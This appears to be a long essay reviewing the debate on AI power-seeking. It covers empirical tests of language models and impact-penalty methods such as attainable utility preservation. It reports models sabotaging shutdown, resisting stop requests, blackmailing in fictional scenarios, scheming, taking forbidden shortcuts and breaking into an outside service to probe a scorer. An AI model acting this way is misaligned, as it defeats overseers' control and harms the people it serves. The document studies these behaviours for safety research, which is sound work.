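Even if most possible goals would lead an agent to take power, developers train real agents on particular tasks, with particular data. Thorstad's other main objection is that facts about permuted values say little about how such an agent will behave. He illustrates it with the two-room environment that he also uses for Dreamland, but with the original single shutdown state. Each room has an entrance and two further states, so with the start and shutdown there are eight states in all. Thorstad considers an agent with the values in the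 first column of numbers, and two rearrangements of them:

| State | Agent's own values | First rearrangement | Second rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | **3** | 1 | 2 |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left entrance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left room, one state | 2 | 2 | **3** |
| Left room, other state | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right entrance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right room, one state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right room, other state | 1 | **3** | 1 |
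| What the agent prefers | Shutdown | Right room | Left room |

There are 1,680 ways to arrange these values. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, 1,210 arrangements favour entering a room, 321 favour shutdown and 149 are ties. But the agent in the first column acts on its own values, so it shuts down. The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other arrangements.

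Thorstad doubts that it could. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of someone who likes robbery and hates helping, but he doesn't think he avoided those values by luck. As with the albino snake, adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. He argues that an intelligent agent with reasonably good training could likewise reliably learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

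In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of his criticism, Thorstad (2024) observes that theorems which assume almost nothing about the designers show at most that designers should use some judgement. Anyone who thinks good judgement won't be enough has to argue for that separately.

Carlsmith does give such an argument. Designers often train a system on a proxy, something that usually correlates with what they want. When developers rewarded a system in a boat-racing game for hitting green blocks along the course, it learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Even a perfect measure of success might not be enough, because a system can learn a different goal that fits its training equally well, as the CoinRun agent did.

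Thorstad accepts that both kinds of mistake happen but doubts that they will be large enough to cause a catastrophe. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but no cause for worry. A catastrophe would require an agent that gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that valued something else so much that it outweighed the harm. He notes that many of the known examples involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a great deal about morality. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

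That answer is evidence of understanding, but weak evidence about what the system would do if it could act on a large scale. Carlsmith had earlier written that he expected capable systems to understand what people want, since they probably need to in order to be capable at all, and that the difficulty is getting them to pursue it for its own sake. Thorstad also acknowledges that an agent with bad goals might have a reason to hide them, in which case its answers in conversation would look much like those of an agent with good goals.

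The example of the old lady also makes the danger seem to require stranger values than it does. An agent might harm people without liking it, because it cares about something else and gives people too little weight, as in the middle row of the drinks table. Instrumental convergence suggests that many different mistakes in an agent's goals could lead to the same kind of behaviour, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce such a mistake. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about training-compatible goals comes closer, but only by assuming that all of those goals are equally likely.

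Tarsney thinks the exact probability may not matter much, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". Gallow's analysis casts doubt on instrumental convergence, but its result can still be alarming because it gives about those odds for a simple choice between accepting and resisting shutdown.

But the even odds come from assuming that we know nothing about the agent's desires. Tarsney doesn't claim that this describes the agents developers will build, and he says that their values might predictably turn out to be safe. Thorstad would put the odds far lower for an agent with reasonable training. He finds that nobody has shown that a wide range of agents would probably pursue catastrophic amounts of power. Tarsney asks instead whether developers could be confident, before deploying a new agent, that training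 had removed any tendency to seek power. One can agree with Thorstad that the case for catastrophe is unproven and still think that developers lack this confidence.

Tarsney would most like to know how likely an agent is to seek power when it is unlikely to succeed and failure would leave it much worse off. Calculating that would require a well-supported distribution over the goals agents actually end up with, and an estimate of the risks they would face in trying to take power from people.

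## What tests of language models show about instrumental goals

Tarsney's question is partly empirical, and since 2025 several groups have tested language models for power-seeking. Most give a model a simulated job and tools such as a command line, then record whether it resists shutdown, takes resources without permission or hides what it has done.

A single action of this kind is weak evidence for instrumental convergence. Suppose a model working on maths problems disables the program that is about to shut it down. It may do this because it can't finish the problems otherwise. But it may also have misread its instructions, imitated one of the many stories about machines that resist shutdown, or repeated a habit from training. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper on how to investigate such cases, makes the general point that a worrying action can have a benign cause such as confusion.

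Good evidence would meet three conditions:

1. Models choose the same means for many different assigned goals.
2. They choose it because it serves the goal, so they stop choosing it when it is useless.
3. The wording of the prompt, imitation of text and trained habits do not explain the choice.

None of the main tests from 2025 and 2026 meets all three. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that even if a model clearly took a step because it helped with one task, that would not show that models with other final goals tend to take the same step.

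### Shutdown in the middle of a maths task

The best-known case is a 2025 study by Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Models worked through a series of maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Thorstad thinks that most of the results for twelve of the other models are evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown.

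Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published in July 2025, repeats the experiment with different instructions. It counts a model as compliant only if it immediately asks for the next problem, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage as resistance. In the first row below, Gemini complied in 7% of episodes, but the other 93% were not all sabotage. Often it tried to submit its answers early or save its work.

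| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro (1,000 episodes each) | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but shutdown means that a newer model replaces this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

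The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 samples. Google DeepMind concludes that the models had two conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, with no clear indication of which took priority. Gemini's written reasoning suggested that it often treated the situation as a puzzle. In 89% of the episodes where it failed to comply despite the warning, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

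Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer instructions and found that some resistance remained. Google DeepMind tested Palisade's wording and confirmed that it worked less well, although it still raised compliance a lot. The two groups agree that wording matters greatly, and disagree mainly about whether any resistance remains once the wording is clear. Seeing no resistance in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that resistance might return in a modified environment.

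A reader of the post objected to the ambiguity explanation. He argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is following the logic of instrumental convergence, and that the clearer instruction only outweighs that logic. In reply, one of the investigators distinguished a narrow form of convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interfere with its current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself in any context. He thought that instruction-following and the narrow form fully explained the experiment's results. The reader answered that the narrow form was what worried him, because a model could work out for each new goal that avoiding shutdown would help.

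I think the reader is right about what the thesis claims, since Russell's coffee robot has no built-in survival instinct either. But the investigator's point matters for safety, because if one sentence in a prompt reliably makes a model put allowing shutdown ahead of its goal, people can give it a goal without also giving it a reason to resist them.

### Prompts that supply the motive

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed 16 models in fictional companies, in scenarios that included a threat to replace the model. According to Anthropic's summary, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider tested would at least sometimes do things such as blackmail or corporate espionage. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

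The 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* calls the evidence for self-preservation weakly positive. In the scenarios, a harmful action was the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. Some also justified their actions by their value to the company. Another reader of the Google DeepMind post noted that models in Anthropic's study seemed to resist shutdown even when they had no specific goal. If so, the models were not always resisting in order to achieve an assigned goal, which makes a trained habit or a more general tendency a more likely explanation.

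InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), consists of 76 written scenarios in six categories, including shutdown evasion, self-replication and deception. A second model judges whether each response proposes or endorses such behaviour. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, added one of two short endings to the prompts. One encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act, and the other required transparency and compliance with human overrides. For Qwen3-30B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, the rate of responses judged to show such behaviour was 81.69% with the first ending and 2.82% with the second. For the base version, which had no training in following instructions, the rate fell less, from 60% to about 25%.

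If a sentence or two can change a benchmark's result this much, the benchmark measures instruction-following as much as any tendency of the model's own. *SchemeArena* (2026) has a similar problem. Adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt raised the rate of scheming to between 74% and 81% in four older models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Once the goal was there, adding pressure had little further effect. This fits the instrumental explanation, since an agent without a goal has no reason to seek the means to achieve one. But a model may also treat an emphatic goal as an instruction to achieve it regardless of the consequences.

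*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested whether training a model to succeed at tasks makes it more likely to pursue instrumental goals, as instrumental convergence might suggest. It used 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, saved at different stages of training. The model showed the behaviour in 25.0% of InstrumentalEval's 76 scenarios after training on example responses, and in 38.2% after training on preferences between responses. During reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could check, the rate peaked at 46.1% and then fell to 11.8%. Thirteen scenarios elicited the behaviour in the first version but not the last, and three did so in the last but not the first.

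This is evidence against a steady increase, but it comes from one small model and a benchmark whose results depend on the judge. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses at the peak. The researchers capped the length of every response, so if later versions wrote longer reasoning, the judge may have seen less of their final answers. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewards tied to single checkable tasks may put less pressure on a model to seek power than broader training would.

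### Shortcuts with and without a use

The most informative test for the second condition varies whether a shortcut is useful. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent must keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It can scale the service down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. Each model attempted each task three times under each of eight conditions. The models took the shortcut in 86 of the 1,680 attempts (5.1%).

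| Condition | Shortcut taken, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but with success described as critical | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential framing | 3 |
| Vague policy | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

(Some of these counts follow from the total and from the differences in percentage points that the paper reports.)

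Use of the shortcut fell from 17 to 1 when it stopped being useful, which is the clearest sign that models took it as a means to an end. However, the policy permitted the shortcut in both conditions, so this comparison doesn't show that usefulness leads models to break rules. The blocked route is better evidence for that, although the models declined the shortcut in 173 of 210 attempts. In the budget task, for instance, GLM-5.1 transferred the credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete. Describing success as critical made no difference, which is surprising if the models were weighing the value of success against the rule, but with so few cases the experiment could have missed a small effect.

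Ambiguity also explains some of these cases. The researchers repeated the blocked condition with two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. Reminding the models of the policy, stating its limits in the prompt, or giving them an approved way to report the problem each reduced this to 4 of 18.

The results are concentrated in a few models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. Three of the seven tasks account for 73 cases. Each task has its own goal and its own shortcut, so the experiment can't show that the same means is useful for many goals.

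*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) found similarly low rates in 2,800 system-administration tasks. The researchers had seven models administer a simulated computer and looked for actions beyond what each task required. For example, a model asked to create a read-only account for an auditor might also give itself extra privileges. After correction for errors by the judging models, the rates ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. The judges detected power-seeking every time the prompts explicitly asked for it, so the low rates are probably not due to judges failing to recognise it.

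These tasks, however, were designed so that more power was helpful but never necessary. Sharadin's comparison between extreme and moderate resources applies here, since a model that can already finish its task gains little from extra privileges. Azarm and colleagues found more pronounced problems elsewhere, with models that exploited flaws in how tasks were scored or resisted changes to their goals.

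### Requests to stop working

The latest results come from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), which inserted six kinds of shutdown request into recordings of software work and asked seven models to respond, in 63,000 tests. Models may suspect that a sudden request to stop is an attack by an outsider, so the study let them check whether a request carried the operator's signature. The researchers had also run a smaller experiment without signatures.

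| Share of requests not obeyed (%) | Bug fixes | Command-line tasks | Real developers' sessions | Command-line tasks, no signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 |

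Doubt about who sent the request to stop seems to explain much of the disobedience. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23% of unsigned requests in command-line tasks and none of the signed ones. It stopped for only 1 of 32 fake requests that the researchers planted in files, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26. Some apparent resistance is therefore caution that an operator might want.

But doubt about authority doesn't explain every case. In the developers' sessions, about 61% of the disobedient responses came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine, though these were fewer than 1% of all responses. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request and then asked for a delay because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". A quarter of the disobedient responses in these sessions explicitly put the task before the request.

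The different kinds of request help to separate a goal of finishing the task from a goal of staying running. One kind told the model that the requesting team had cancelled the task and would not use its changes, which removes any reason to finish. It produced the least disobedience in all three settings, including 0.3% in the developers' sessions, compared with 2.7% for a plain request to stop. A model with a goal of staying running would have had as much reason to resist after a cancellation. But cancellation may not fully explain the difference, because a request that mentioned a human overseer and did not cancel the task had a rate of only 0.4%.

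### Trained habits and real motives

A model's stated reasons aren't enough to establish why it acted. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models on example answers that treat continued operation as worth preserving. One answer, to the question "Are you alive?", explains that a shutdown would lose unfinished work and accumulated context. The paper then tested the models in 36 longer scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar events. Self-preserving arguments carried over to these scenarios, most strongly after training on answers rewritten to include self-preservation. The models gave good instrumental reasons for staying on because they had been trained on text that gave such reasons.

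Some reported behaviour doesn't seem to help the model do its task. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes findings that models protect other models from shutdown, often without an explicit incentive. Protecting another model could help with some goals, but imitation of human loyalty would explain the behaviour at least as well.

Simulated tests also don't show how often such behaviour occurs in real use. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that critics make this complaint about experiments that deliberately search for bad behaviour. In a real incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding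 how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

If METR is right, the agents sought access to Hugging Face to get a passing score, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. This is much stronger evidence of instrumental behaviour than a conversation about a hypothetical shutdown. But the agents were all taking the same test, so the incident doesn't show that agents with different final goals would seek the same access. The investigation also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern.

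### Comparing models with optimal policies

Experiments can show whether the assumptions of a theorem about optimal policies fit a given language model, but they can't refute the theorem, because it follows from those assumptions. None of these tests establishes that a model has a fixed reward function, let alone that it maximises one.

A test closer to the theorems would keep the environment the same and permute the goal. Researchers could let a model choose among Off, Coffee and Tea, and assign three different values to these options in all six possible ways, as in the Pac-Man example. A model that pursues its assigned goal will keep running in four cases and shut down in two. A model with a habit of avoiding shutdown will keep running in all six, so constant resistance would count against the instrumental explanation. If every case includes a request to stop, a model that always obeys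 such requests will shut down in all six. The published tests mostly vary pressure, wording or usefulness, and their assigned goals nearly always require the model to keep working.

Low rates of resistance don't conflict with the theorems either. If training has taught a model to give priority to requests to stop, stopping may be optimal for the goal it has learned, as it was for the coffee robot with the power-saving function.

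The tasks in these tests are also much shorter than those covered by the theorems about long-run average reward. In *SysAdmin*, a model had at most 25 turns per task and ten tasks in a row. A model that expects its work to end soon has little use for resources that would only help later, so these results give little evidence about what the same model would do with a goal that took years.

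## Penalising changes in what an agent can achieve

The theorems on optimal policies are about most reward functions, but a designer has to write only one. Even if power helps with most goals, the designer can look for a reward function that penalises gaining it. This research began with the smaller problem of *side effects*, which are changes an agent causes that its task doesn't require.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study the problem in small grids, including this one:

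```
# # # # # #
# . A # # #
# . X . . #
# # . . . #
# # # . G #
# # # # # #
```

A is a robot, X is a box, G is the goal and # is a wall. The robot can push the box but can't pull it. The robot receives 50 points for reaching G and loses 1 point per move. The shortest route takes five moves and starts by pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays forever. A seven-move route goes round to the left and pushes the box to the right, where the robot can still move it. The designers would prefer the longer route, but the reward doesn't depend on the box, so an ordinary learning agent takes the short one.

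The designers could add a penalty for boxes in corners, but they would have to think of it in advance and do the same for vases, files and everything else the robot might disturb. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes reward design as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, watch the agent optimise it, and correct it. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, they can fix the reward function and lose little. If it breaks expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. The aim of *conservative agency* is an agent that does its task while preserving its ability to do others.

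### Counting the states that remain reachable

The simplest remedy is to penalise any irreversible action. But some tasks require one, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and once the agent has done one irreversible thing, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid a second. The penalty is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. In the grid above, both pushes are irreversible, because a robot that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. Both routes therefore carry the same penalty, and the robot takes the short one.

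*Relative reachability* measures how much an action puts out of reach. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. Without discounting, this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get from *x* to *y*. With discounting, it is lower the longer the journey takes. The penalty in state *s* is the average loss of reachability compared with a baseline state *s′*, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

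$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

The agent maximises its task reward minus a multiple of this penalty. At the start, the robot can reach 60 arrangements of itself and the box. After pushing the box into the corner it can reach only 10, and after pushing it to the right it can reach 47. Without discounting, the penalty is 50/60 (0.83) for pushing the box into the corner and 13/60 (0.22) for pushing it to the right. If the multiple is large enough, the reduction in penalty outweighs two extra moves. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with this penalty performed almost optimally on the grid, while agents with the penalty for irreversibility did no better than agents with no penalty.

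Relative reachability still depends on how one counts states. In a room with ten vases, each whole or broken, breaking the first vase puts half of the 1,024 arrangements out of reach, and breaking the second removes only another quarter, so the penalty for breaking all ten is less than twice the penalty for breaking one.

### The formula for attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, looks at goals instead of states. In addition to the task reward *R*, the designer supplies *N* auxiliary reward functions. For each of them, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the attainable value: what the agent could collect if it took action *a* now and from then on did its best for auxiliary goal *i*. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, Turner and colleagues define the agent's new reward as

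$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. The denominator stops the units of the auxiliary rewards from mattering, since multiplying them all by ten leaves the fraction unchanged. (It requires positive auxiliary rewards. The designer can also divide by the penalty for some mild action instead.)

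Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, λ is 1, and doing nothing earns no task reward and leaves attainable values of 4, 5 and 6. The denominator is then 15.

| Action | Attainable values | Sum of absolute changes | Task reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4, 5, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drastic | 7, 5, 2 | 3 + 0 + 4 = 7 | 0.4 | 0.4 − 7/15 ≈ −0.07 |
| Mild | 4.5, 5, 5.5 | 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 1/15 ≈ 0.23 |

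The drastic action is better for the task but scores worse than doing nothing, so the mild one wins. With λ below 0.25 the drastic action would win, and with λ above 4.5 the best choice would be to do nothing. (The table compares scores for a single step, whereas an actual agent maximises their discounted sum.)

### Tests in five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grids, each with one tempting mistake:

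| Grid | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth |
| Correction | Disabling an off switch |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person |

The agent observed a reward of 1 for completing its task. If it made the mistake, the evaluation deducted 2 points, but the agent never saw this deduction. The 30 auxiliary reward functions gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so none of them described the mistake. In Correction, the episode ends after two steps, too soon to reach the goal, unless the agent disables the switch. The best result there is to leave the task unfinished.

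| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, learned without a model of the grid | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
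| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The bottom four rows are ablations, each of which changes one feature of AUP's design. They show that these details matter more than the choice between states and goals. The comparison used the original form of relative reachability, which penalised only losses and compared the present with a world in which the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used AUP's choices on these two points. Its other disadvantage is that it needs a value for every pair of states, while AUP learns only one value function per auxiliary goal.

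### Why random goals are enough

In Options, five random auxiliary goals were enough. This is surprising because random goals aren't based on what the designers care about. Turner and colleagues' explanation is that attainable values are correlated, so an action that makes one goal harder to achieve usually does the same to many others, including the one the designers should have specified.

The box grid shows where the correlation comes from. Suppose the robot is very patient, can stay wherever it likes, and has a goal that gives each of the 60 arrangements an independent random reward. It will want to settle in its favourite arrangement. Pushing the box into the corner puts that favourite out of reach with probability 5/6, compared with 13/60 for pushing it to the right. With five such goals, the chance that all five favourites stay reachable after the corner push is (1/6)⁵, or about 1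 in 8,000. The theorems rest on the same counting argument. Most goals favour the larger set of arrangements, so when that set is lost, a handful of random goals will nearly always include one whose favourite is lost with it.

It also has the weakness of that argument. If the designers care about something that hardly affects which states the agent can reach, such as a scratch on the box, it will barely change how well the agent can achieve random goals over states. Turner and colleagues suggest using learned goals in richer environments. An agent that had learned to handle vases, clean floors and make widgets could use those value functions in a more ambitious job, where it would be penalised for anything that affected vases, floors or the widget machine.

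### The connection with POWER

POWER, the normalised average of attainable value over many reward functions, uses the same ingredients as the AUP penalty. If the auxiliary goals give each state an independent reward from the same distribution, as they did in the gridworlds, the connection is exact. Let $s_a$ and $s_\varnothing$ be the states that follow acting and doing nothing. Then

$$\text{POWER}(s_a) - \text{POWER}(s_\varnothing) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big],$$

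where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the auxiliary goals and, if the outcome of an action is uncertain, POWER is averaged over the possible next states. For the patient robot with uniform rewards, POWER starts at 60/61, or 0.984. It falls to 0.909 if the robot pushes the box into the corner, and to 0.979 if it pushes the box to the right.

AUP averages the sizes of the changes, whereas POWER lets gains and losses cancel. The average change can't be larger than the average size of a change, so an action with a small AUP penalty also changes POWER very little. But an action that changes POWER very little can still have a large AUP penalty. In the worked example, the drastic action lowers the average attainable value only slightly, from 5 to 4.67, but gets a large penalty because it helps one goal and harms another.

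AUP therefore penalises changes in the quantity that optimal agents tend to raise. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the method for this purpose. The penalty doesn't contradict the theorems, since they allow exceptions in every orbit and the designer is deliberately choosing one. Under the penalty, the premise that the agent values power only for what power can bring no longer holds. Tarsney had allowed for an agent averse to seeking power itself, and AUP is a method for building one.

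### Penalising gains, losses or both

If the worry is power, penalising an agent for losing abilities may seem unnecessary. If the worry is damage, penalising it for gaining them seems equally odd. The three possibilities give these scores in the worked example:

| What the penalty covers | Drastic action | Mild action |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | −0.07 | 0.23 |
| Losses only | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Gains only | 0.20 | 0.27 |

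The agent chooses the mild action in every row. Without that option, it would do nothing under the first rule and take the drastic action under the other two.

Penalising only losses doesn't stop an agent from disabling its off switch. Suppose the agent will be switched off in two steps if it does nothing. Once off, it can achieve nothing, so disabling the switch raises its attainable value for almost every goal. A penalty on losses ignores this increase, and the agent in the Correction environment disabled the switch. Krakovna and colleagues found the same when they compared the agent's situation with one in which it had never acted. With both relative reachability and AUP, agents left the switch alone if the penalty covered all changes and disabled it if the penalty covered only losses.

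Penalising only gains would discourage the agent from disabling the switch or hoarding resources, but it would let the agent break vases, since that only reduces what it can do. If the penalty applied to the agent's total ability rather than to each goal separately, the agent could also offset a gain by first destroying something else. Penalising all changes discourages both power-seeking and destruction, and it gives the agent no reason to switch itself off when nobody has asked it to. However, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, it also hinders improvements that people would welcome.

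AUP penalises avoiding shutdown only if doing nothing leads to shutdown. Suppose the coffee robot has three auxiliary goals, which assign a reward of 1 to Off, Coffee and Tea respectively. At γ = 0.9, the attainable values are 9, 0 and 0 if it accepts shutdown, and 0, 8.1 and 8.1 if it continues to run. The absolute differences add up to 25.2, whichever option is the baseline. AUP therefore penalises the robot for running if doing nothing means letting the operator press the switch, but for accepting shutdown if doing nothing means carrying on to the Kitchen as usual.

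### SafeLife

The gridworlds had a few dozen states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applies the same idea to SafeLife, a game with billions of states that Wainwright and Eckersley introduced in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. The agent walks around, creating and destroying cells to earn points. Some levels also contain fragile green patterns, which earn nothing. The side-effect score measures how far these patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent, and disturbing one adds about 4 to the score. Wainwright and Eckersley's agents played well but did a lot of damage.

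With billions of states, the researchers couldn't assign a random reward to each. They let an agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. They spent another million steps learning its attainable value, then trained the agent with the penalty while raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1. This version averages the penalty over auxiliary goals and drops the denominator. The comparison is with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the points alone:

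| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

A cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its original state, did better than AUP on side effects in two of the tasks without random changes, but its agent earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually wandered and earned nothing.

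These were strong results in 2020, but they varied with the levels. On a separate set of levels for the first task, side effects with the same settings were just over half of PPO's, rather than 28%. Turner and colleagues also couldn't explain why one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, when more had been better in the gridworlds. They mostly tested agents on the same levels used for training. When every episode used a new level, side effects rose but stayed below PPO's.

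The experiments show less about power-seeking. The score measured damage to green patterns, and no result concerned an off switch. The SafeLife agents also learned their values without a model that could look ahead, as did one version of AUP that failed Correction. The method that scaled up is therefore closer to that version than to full AUP, which did not interfere with the switch.

Later work on language models has mostly borrowed the general idea of a penalty. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have usually studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating them, not when training them. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents ask each other for favours, some of which harm a team that isn't present. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the harm rate from 43.9% to 24.1% and the share of favours granted from 77.5%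 to 70.5%. This is a useful tradeoff, but someone has to specify what counts as harm to the absent team, which AUP was meant to make unnecessary.

### What counts as doing nothing

Every version of the penalty needs a baseline, and the obvious choices create bad incentives. If the agent compares the present with the starting state, it is penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Once the person has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi, so agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty.

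Comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted solves that problem but causes another. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the world without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalised at every step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties. Researchers call this *offsetting*.

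AUP uses a *stepwise* baseline, which compares the agent's action at each step with doing nothing from its current state. The agent is penalised only once for rescuing the vase, when it does so, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But looking one step ahead can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, then by the time the vase hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing further, so the comparison at that step misses the breakage.

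The off switch has the same problem. If the agent has two steps in which to disable it, doing nothing on the first step barely reduces attainable value, because an agent pursuing an auxiliary goal could still disable the switch on the second. At γ = 0.996, with a single auxiliary goal that rewards staying on, the penalty for disabling the switch is then at most 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. Turner and colleagues fix this by simulating what happens if the agent does nothing for several more steps after each choice. This requires a model of the grid, so the version of AUP that learned without one couldn't make the comparison, and it disabled the switch.

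These simulations have their own drawbacks. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that if the agent considers a jump, the simulation has it do nothing afterwards, so it can't plan its landing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe a case where an agent ought to undo its own effects. The agent opens the door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. As soon as the agent opens the door, the simulation predicts the broken vase and the agent incurs the penalty. Closing the door wouldn't cancel that penalty, and an open door is now the default, so the agent walks off without closing it and the vase breaks.

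For this reason Krakovna and colleagues returned to comparing the present with a world in which the agent never acted. Their agent receives a bonus for staying able to complete possible future tasks, but only tasks that would also have been possible if it had never acted. An exact version of the method avoided both side effects and interference in all four grids where they could run it. The largest grid required a neural-network approximation, which still caused about one of three possible side effects per episode. When each action has only one possible outcome, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. It therefore penalises only losses and gives the agent no direct reason to leave an off switch alone.

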